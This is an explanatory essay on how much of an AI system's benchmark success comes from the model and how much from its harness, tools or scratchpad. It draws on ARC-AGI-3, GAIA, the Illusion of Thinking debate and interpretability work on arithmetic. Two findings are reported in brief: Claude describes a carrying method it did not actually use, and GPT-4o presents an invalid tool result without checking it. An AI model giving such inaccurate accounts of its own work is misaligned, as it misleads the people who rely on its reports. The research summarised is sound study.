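ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions an AI system needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

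The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but the model has to choose what to keep in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarises the older part of a long conversation.

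The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. This table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
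| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The reasoning setting changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the other. This is a large interaction, although scores near 100% have little room to differ. The better results also cost less, with the 99.9% run at about $19,000 and the 62.7% run at about $26,000.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because every model gets the same interface, so no model can gain an advantage from its developer's memory features. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should solve the games under these conditions. It sees the Provider Adapter as a separate test of how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. It now plans to publish both scores.

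A harness that is the same for every model can still suit some better than others. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in that harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so it concluded that the harness caused much of Sol's confusion. In philosophical terms, it was claiming that the harness had masked an ability.

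François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, partly agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that developers build for the test or that contain knowledge of its format. But he accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons between companies less equal.

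When Astra came out, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system earned this score, while the product on sale is a model. This is only partly fair, because Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness is also the score of an assembled system, just a simpler one. TNW has a better point about the many news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

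That is still a difference of 55 points between two models in one harness. With the memory features, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 38.3%, though Sol's figure comes from the public games and OpenAI's own version of the harness. Astra therefore ranked above Sol with and without these features, as we would expect if competence belongs to the model, but the scores changed a great deal.

The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is less clear. Its official score is 30.16%, roughly half of Astra's score in the Standard harness. But Strands Agents, an open-source software project, claims that Opus 5 reached 99.95% in its harness. If that is right, Astra's lead disappears once both models have a good enough harness. The tie would not show that the models are equally able, because a test can't distinguish between two models that both nearly complete it. It would also matter whether the Strands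 harness contained knowledge of the games, which Chollet's rule forbids.

### Three harness designs on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his predictions in advance and then compared three designs:

- **ReAct** has the model alternate between reasoning and acting.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater** divides the work into three roles, which plan the task, carry out the steps and review progress.
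- **Planner-then-executor** has the model write a plan without tools, then start afresh with the plan and the tools.

He ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. The set had 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each. The table shows the difference between each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses, in percentage points.

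| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The largest difference is for Opus, which got 56% of the harder questions right with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. These figures leave out runs affected by a software fault, which occurred only with Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the difference for Opus from 28 points to 14.

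Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Among Anthropic's models, this was true on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus, the most capable, had the largest difference. He also tested for an interaction between harness and AI model by comparing two statistical models, one in which a harness helps every AI model equally and one in which its effect can vary. The one that allowed variation fitted the results much better (χ² = 122.18 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001), and it still did when he included the faulty runs.

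His figures also imply that the harness changed which of two models scored higher. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 led Gemini by about 76% to 69% with ReAct, but Gemini led by 86% to 82% with Planner-then-executor. With only 86 questions, leads of this size could be due to chance.

The 28-point difference reflects the tools the models had as well as how the harness organised their work. Starace left ReAct with its original tools, which included a web browser but no text editor, while the other two designs both had a search tool and an editor. Opus gained about equally from those two designs, so their shared tools may account for much of the improvement. He also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and the results might differ with it on.

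### Whether the order of the models survives

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, uses ten models, seven harnesses and 274 office and programming tasks, and scores the finished files with automatic checks. For nine of the models, each model's scores in its best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1% in the OpenCode harness and 25.9% in Goose.

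GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score in six of the seven harnesses, and even its worst score was better than Gemma-4-31B's best. But five different models came second in those six harnesses. Changing the harness thus often changes the order of models with similar scores, but it tends to preserve large differences.

Qwen and Gemma provide a real case of two models changing places.

| | OpenCode | Goose |
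|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1% | 25.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.3% | 52.7% |

Qwen leads by about 6 points in one harness and trails by about 27 in the other. Yao and colleagues attribute Qwen's trouble partly to choosing tools that did not work with its set-up and partly to failing to continue the task after correcting the error.

Other studies have found smaller changes with the same consequence. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that adding a single search component reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming test. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness.

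But the ranking of models does not always change. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 AI research tasks, using Claude Code, each developer's own harness and OpenCode. The three models kept the same order throughout. Each model's best-of-three score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. The harness mainly affected how consistent the attempts were.

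Some apparent effects of the harness are noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks and found differences of up to 27 points for the same model. When the researchers repeated one run with identical settings, the score rose from 73% to 87%, a change about half as large as the biggest difference between harnesses. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the changes among their closely matched models may also be noise.

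### Whether models or harnesses explain more of the variation

Wang and colleagues tested five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, running every combination three times. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%. These shares varied by task, and the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% on questions about long patient histories, which do not fit into the model's input all at once.

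Gundlach, Brown and colleagues concluded instead, in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), that harnesses explain more of the variation in scores than models do. They examined 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results that usually includes more than one harness for each test. They predicted scores, converted to log-odds, from the price of each run and the test it belonged to, which explained about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the identity of the harness improved this prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

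This finding is more about value for money than about whether harnesses matter more than models to what a system can do. Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, and better models usually cost more to run, so their method attributes part of the difference between models to price. In some cases, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers also note that most of the harnesses in their data appear on only one test, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the harness from that of the test.

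Any such percentage depends on which models and harnesses are compared. If Wang and colleagues had used five nearly identical models, the model's share would have been close to zero. If they had included a harness that never submitted an answer, the harness's share would have been much higher.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the same leaderboard and asked how far one can trust its rankings. They define the reliability of a ranking of models roughly as follows, with t tasks and h harnesses:

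> reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variation due to lasting differences between the models. MT is the variation that arises because particular models suit particular tasks, MH is the variation that arises because particular models suit particular harnesses, and R is all other variation. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking reflects only the lasting differences. Testing on more tasks shrinks two of the terms but not MH/h, so no number of tasks can make up for having tried only two harnesses. On one web-browsing test, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

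Across nine tests, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a product without reliably showing which model is better. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Hardy and colleagues found no sign that models vary more than harnesses overall, or the reverse.

Low reliability can result from comparing models that are about equally good, so it does not by itself show that competence belongs to the system. There is also evidence that the lasting differences between models are real. Hardy and colleagues combined the nine tests to estimate how good each model was apart from its harness. These estimates agreed with the models' results on four other tests better than simple average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. Three of those comparisons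 involved only six or seven models, so the improvement is uncertain, but it is what one would expect if some of a model's competence carries over from one harness to another.

### Removing an obstacle or supplying the skill

Suppose a network gets 3% of five-digit products right in one harness and 99% in another. If the first harness cut every number off after four digits and the second does not, the network could multiply all along. If the second harness instead added a calculator, the scores would be the same, but the network may still be unable to multiply.

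Comparing more models does not solve the problem. If every harness in a study includes a calculator, the models may keep the same ranking because some are better at using calculators, even if none can multiply. A change in ranking is just as ambiguous. Two fragile glasses may swap ranks in a drop test if someone swaps their boxes, though neither glass has changed. Someone who thinks competence belongs to the model can therefore say that Goose masks what Qwen can do, while someone who thinks it belongs to the system can say that Qwen with Goose lacks a competence that Qwen with OpenCode has.

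Researchers can make progress by changing one part of a harness at a time and examining what goes wrong. Wang and colleagues built a harness for this purpose. In one experiment, they hid its tools behind a search function and required the model to run any tool it found through a special command. Another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, found the tools but called them by name instead of using the command, so the harness rejected the calls. In an existing harness with a similar search function, switching the function off raised the same model's score on 12 web tasks from 17% to 50%. Only the way of calling the tools changed, so switching the function off seems to have removed an obstacle.

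They also found that the harness often affected whether the system gave an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the proportion of questions answered varied by as much as 54 points between harnesses. On questions that the system answered with every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. This again suggests obstacles, although those may have been easier questions for which any harness would suffice.

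Summaries of earlier work are harder to classify. When Wang and colleagues disabled summarising, the Qwen model's history exceeded the space available in 67 of 72 runs on the web tasks, and its score fell from 44% to 5%. The model had written the summaries itself, so the harness added no outside knowledge. But the harness controlled when to summarise, and managing a long task is arguably part of being able to do it.

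The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's own reasoning, which supports OpenAI's claim that keeping it removes an obstacle. But the Standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down, and the Provider Adapter does some of that for the model. As with the letter puzzles that require counting, the same aid can reveal one ability while partly substituting for another.

A fit between model and harness may also come from training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train its models inside Claude Code, so that the two improve together. Like a key cut for a particular lock, the network would then do better in that harness because of its own parameters, even though the advantage would disappear in other harnesses. The evidence for such an advantage is mixed. In Yao and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in five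 of the other six harnesses.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the guards would move. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who took the test had no code interpreter. But Astra wrote these programs itself, and its score could have been the same if someone had supplied them.

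## What the model contributes when it succeeds with a tool or scratchpad

When a system succeeds with a tool or scratchpad, its score does not show how much of the work the network did. One way to find out is to go through a task step by step and note what the network computes and what something else computes. Long multiplication is a convenient example because most people know the steps.

### One multiplication done three ways

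Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 48,213 × 27,064. Even if the network answers directly, the software has to run it several times, because the answer, 1,304,836,632, is several tokens long. The network must produce the first digits before it has written any partial results. Later runs can use the digits already written, but these are parts of the answer rather than intermediate steps.

With a scratchpad, the network first writes a partial product for each digit of 27,064 except the zero:

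> 48,213 × 4 = 192,852
>
> 48,213 × 60 = 2,892,780
>
> 48,213 × 7,000 = 337,491,000
>
> 48,213 × 20,000 = 964,260,000

It then adds the four numbers. With a calculator, the network writes a request containing the two original numbers, the harness passes the request to the calculator, and the network copies the result into its reply.

| Step | Direct answer | Scratchpad | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
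| Recognise that the question asks for a product | Network | Network | Network |
| Decide how to get it | Network | Network | Network |
| Find the partial products | Network, if it uses any | Network | Calculator |
| Store the partial products | Network's internal activity | Written text | Calculator |
| Add and carry | Network, if it uses this method | Network | Calculator |
| State the answer | Network | Network | Network, by copying |

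The scratchpad handles only the storage, while the calculator does all the arithmetic. But the table does not show how the network does its part of the work. A network that had memorised this product could also answer directly, but its success would be shallow, like Carla's, because it would come from lookup.

### How networks do arithmetic

The evidence that language models use a "bag of heuristics" comes from Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. By altering the activity of parts of a network and observing how its answers changed, they identified a small set of neurons responsible for most of its success at simple arithmetic. They then sorted these neurons by the numerical patterns that activate them. One neuron, for example, responds to answers between 4 and 6 and to answers that match the pattern 005. The token it favours most is 5, but its top ten also include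 948 and 891, so it cannot determine an answer by itself. The network ranks the right answer highest because many such neurons favour it at once.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a more interpretable network to imitate the model, traced which of its components influenced the answer, and tested the result by suppressing the corresponding activity in the model itself. They found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

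Later work found more structure in how models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining rotations, like moving the hands of a clock. A rotation that repeats every ten numbers tracks the last digit. The heuristics may be partly the same mechanism, since a neuron that responds to part of that rotation would look like a rule about last digits.

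Unlike memorised answers, these methods cover sums that were not in the network's training data. But a method that works across one kind of problem can fail on another. A rough estimate and a last digit are enough to identify 95. For 48,213 × 27,064, they might give about 1.3 billion and a last digit of 2, which leaves seven of the ten digits unknown.

A network can learn a better method. Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers without written working. Ordinary training produced less than 1% accuracy. Another network, trained with written steps that the researchers gradually removed, reached 100%. They found that this network computed products of pairs of digits, stored them and retrieved them when needed, which is close to what Ben does in his head. Unaided success can therefore have a shallow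 or a deep basis, and a score alone does not show which.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation in which every step depends on the previous one may need more steps than the network has layers. For example, the natural way to find the final order of five cups in a row after a series of swaps is to make the swaps one at a time, so a longer series takes more steps.

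William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, every problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Most computer scientists believe that the cup problem is outside this class.

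Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) then showed what changes when the network can write intermediate steps and read them back. For an input of length n, the results are roughly as follows.

| Steps the network can write | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Also problems like the cups, where it must track one of a fixed number of states |
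| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Writing helps with the cups because a network that writes the new order after each swap has to make only one swap per step. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related theorem by Li and colleagues (2024), which assumes that precision stays fixed however long the input is. With written steps, a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve serial problems that would otherwise need a number of layers proportional to their length. More exactly, T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, because the network can write the output of one gate at a time. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰.

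Multiplication is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰, so under Li and colleagues' assumptions, no single transformer can multiply numbers of every length in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal's limit does not rule out such a transformer. Neither result rules out a network that multiplies five-digit numbers, since a large enough one could store all 8.1 billion products.

The theorems concern what a network could do with some setting of its parameters, which may be far from what it does after training. *The Deterministic Horizon* tested twelve AI systems on eight kinds of task that require an exact chain of steps. Accuracy collapsed once a problem needed more than roughly 19 to 31 steps, and further training did not fix this. Passing the work to an outside tool was much more reliable. In practice, writing more steps lets a network attempt longer calculations but also gives it more chances to make a mistake.

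### Whether the scratchpad is part of the model

The text on a scratchpad is outside the bare network but, unlike a calculator's result, comes only from the question and the network. An exact copy of the network with a blank scratchpad would therefore be disposed to write and use the same kind of working. One can treat the scratchpad as part of the triggering condition and the disposition as the network's own, as with Ana's disposition to answer correctly *if handed a calculator*. Unlike the calculator, which does the arithmetic for Ana, the scratchpad only gives the network somewhere to write.

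A person doing arithmetic on paper is a similar case. Clark and Chalmers would count the paper as part of her thinking, and their opponents would not, but both can agree that the arithmetic is hers.

The comparison is imperfect because a person remembers some of what she wrote even if someone takes the page away, while a network keeps nothing from one run to the next. Software often saves the network's earlier internal activity to avoid repeating work, but it could recompute all of it from the text.

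In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained transformers to produce a row of dots before answering. The transformers then solved two algorithmic problems that they could not solve when they answered immediately. The dots would not help a person with pencil and paper, since they record nothing. They help a transformer because each extra token lets the network do more calculations in parallel. Here the calculation takes place entirely inside the network, though it depends on the extra text. The cup problem, however, requires longer chains of steps, which are possible only when the results are written down.

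Some aids store or find information without transforming it. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave tools to state-space models, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. In one task, the tool listed every occurrence of a given piece of text in the input. Using it, the models solved problems about networks of 1,000 connected points, larger than the networks in their training. The tool found the relevant lines, but the models had to choose what to search for and work out the answer.

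### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that written reasoning does less than it appears to. They tested "reasoning models", which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on four puzzles that get harder as a number n increases.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
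|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for n = 3 |
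| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

A simulator checked every move. Most tests gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the output limit. Giving them the solution method did not help, even though they then only had to carry it out.

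The first objection was that some solutions were too long for the token limit. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for n disks needs about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1). Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models also stopped early, saying they wanted to avoid a long answer. But as Lawsen acknowledges, most models collapsed before nine disks, where solutions are well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came after about 40. They removed puzzles with more than twelve disks from a revised version of their paper.

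A second objection is that small errors accumulate. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would solve the thirteen-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. The Apple results partly fit this pattern. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it would solve about 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Such a model could be following the right method and occasionally slipping, much as Chomsky's speaker knows the grammar but makes mistakes. However, a constant error rate would not explain why models wrote less on harder puzzles. It also fits poorly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, which included more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but a failure before move 50 with twelve.

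Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing test is decisive for the larger puzzles. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the test marked models wrong for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the unsolvable items. Shojaee and colleagues responded by restricting their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They point out that models already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves, so length does not explain the failure. Claude made only about four valid moves on this puzzle, although it solved five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31, almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples are rarer on the web. If so, some of the success on Hanoi may depend on familiarity with the puzzle, which would make it partly like Carla's success with her list.

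The last disagreement was about tools. Khan and colleagues complain that the test made models write out thousands of moves when they could have written a program. Shojaee and colleagues reply that this is like a student objecting to integrating by hand in an exam because software could do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands. This is a good reason to exclude tools from a test of the unaided model, but it does not show that the unaided model is the only thing worth testing.

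### The same puzzles with tools

Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the Tower of Hanoi solution for fifteen disks. He reports very high accuracy but ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves. A Hanoi program is a standard exercise for beginners, so a model might reproduce one from memory, and the computer running it would generate all 32,767 moves.

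Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, made a more informative comparison. They tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones in four conditions, with five attempts each:

- The model answered directly.
- The model wrote a program and then worked through the program itself.
- The model used a scratchpad, saving notes and parts of its answer over up to five rounds.
- The model wrote a program and a Python interpreter ran it.

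With nine or more disks, all four models failed every time in the first three conditions and succeeded every time with the interpreter. In this puzzle, the models could evidently write a correct program but needed the interpreter to carry out its many steps.

Blocks World gave a more varied pattern. These are DeepSeek-R1's successes out of five.

| Blocks | Direct | Works through its own program | Scratchpad | Interpreter |
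|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Here the scratchpad helped with up to eleven blocks, which suggests that a lack of space to write had hidden some of the model's ability. The model also received three worked examples of how to use the scratchpad, which may account for part of the improvement. With the same interpreter, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, solved only one in five at every size, so the network must still be able to write the right program. No model solved Checker Jumping with three or more checkers of each colour under any condition.

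Song and colleagues' River Crossing results need more caution. They report that R1 with an interpreter solved four out of five puzzles with seven, nine, eleven and thirteen pairs, and say they kept Apple's boat sizes. But those puzzles have no solution with Apple's three-person boat, so either the boat was larger or the checking was faulty.

Khan and colleagues compared how two models used the same tool. Without it, the reasoning model o4-mini sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, both o4-mini and the ordinary model GPT-4o solved puzzles with up to five pairs by searching through the possible moves. With twenty pairs and a boat for four, there were too many possibilities to search, and both models began with a faulty plan. GPT-4o ran its plan and presented the invalid result, while o4-mini simulated its plan, found the error and switched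 to a method that worked. This is a case study of two models on one puzzle, so it cannot establish a general difference between kinds of model. But it illustrates what cognitive integration might look like in an AI system, since o4-mini used the tool to check its own plan as well as to solve the puzzle.

### Deciding when to use a tool

Someone who uses a calculator well knows when she needs it, which keys to press and when to doubt the result. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the first of these skills. They argue that whether a problem requires a tool depends on the model, so they gave each of four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without a calculator. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if it got that problem wrong at least once. They then offered the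 calculator and recorded whether the model called it. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Called the calculator when it needed it | Called it when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% |

Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator slightly more often for problems it could already do than for those it could not. Depending on the model, between 26.5% and 54.0% of decisions about whether to call the calculator did not match the model's needs. A model was counted as needing the calculator even for problems it got right nine times out of ten, so some of the missed calls may have done little harm. Calling a calculator for an easy sum may be merely wasteful.

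Cheng and colleagues then looked for the source of the mismatch. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a network's internal activity whether the network needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. For arithmetic, the first classifier often worked fairly well, even when the model made the wrong choice. They conclude that most of the errors arise between recognising the need and acting on it. This is plausible but not certain, because a classifier can pick up information that the network itself never uses. The gap they infer is also a "knowing-doing gap", but it differs from the one van Duijn and colleagues describe between producing an algorithm and carrying it out.

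A model may also decide to call a tool but fail to do it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason before acting reduced its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid request. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones, so they did not solve the problem of needless calls.

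A tool can lower a model's performance even when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on 500 questions, with and without a related tool they did not need. The proportion they answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although the model called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Since the model could answer nearly all the questions without the tool, the tool seems to have masked an ability the model still had. A test that always provides tools could therefore underestimate a network's abilities, as a test without them can.

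*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that leading models called a tool 19.8% of the time on average even when every available tool was irrelevant to the question. Error rates for open-source models were as high as 37.5%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a newer model, also does not reliably limit its tool calls to cases where they help.

Training can improve these choices. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trained a model that works with images, rewarding it for tool calls that supplied evidence it needed. In the resulting model, 78.8% of calls were both necessary and used, compared with 69.0% for a rival model of similar size. Its rate of repeated calls was 1.0%, compared with 13.5% for a version trained without this reward. The most common kind of wasted call was still a call to the wrong tool. Because the training changed the network's parameters, the improvement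 belongs to the network, even though it can appear only when tools are available.

### Success when the prerequisites are supplied

A model may fail a task because it got an earlier step wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, a Google paper from September 2026, tests for this by putting the correct results of the earlier steps, called prerequisites, in the prompt. The model's success rate is called its natural capability (NC) without this help and its intrinsic capability (IC) with it. The share of errors that the correct prerequisites remove is (IC − NC) / (1 − NC).

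The researchers divided ten tasks involving images and video into 46 smaller ones and tested twelve models. The table gives the average results by type of task.

| Type of task | Natural capability | Intrinsic capability | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | About 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

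The models' natural capability was lowest on cognitive tasks. Once the models had the right prerequisites, they did better on these tasks than on spatial or temporal ones, so many apparent reasoning failures began with mistakes about what was in the picture or where it was. Supplying only the most useful prerequisite produced 84% of the full improvement.

The researchers also supplied wrong answers. These lowered every model's score on perception and spatial tasks but raised the scores of ten of the twelve models on cognitive tasks. Wrong answers may help by showing the model how to divide the problem into steps, and correct answers may help partly for the same reason. If so, a high intrinsic score partly reflects a hint about how to approach the problem.

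By the philosophers' duplication test, the disposition to succeed when given correct prerequisites is intrinsic to the network, since any exact copy would have it. The dispositions to succeed without being given them and to succeed despite wrong ones are intrinsic for the same reason. The three differ in their triggering conditions, but a change of surroundings alone could not remove any of them. A model can also have high intrinsic capability in the Google researchers' sense and still depend completely on help, if only a tool ever supplies the prerequisites.

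Their measure also depends on which prerequisites the researchers list. If they supplied the four partial products for 48,213 × 27,064, the test would measure whether the network can add them. If they listed only the products of single digits, the network would still have to combine these and carry. If they counted the calculator's result as a prerequisite, the network would only have to copy it, so a network that could not multiply at all might have an intrinsic capability close to 1.
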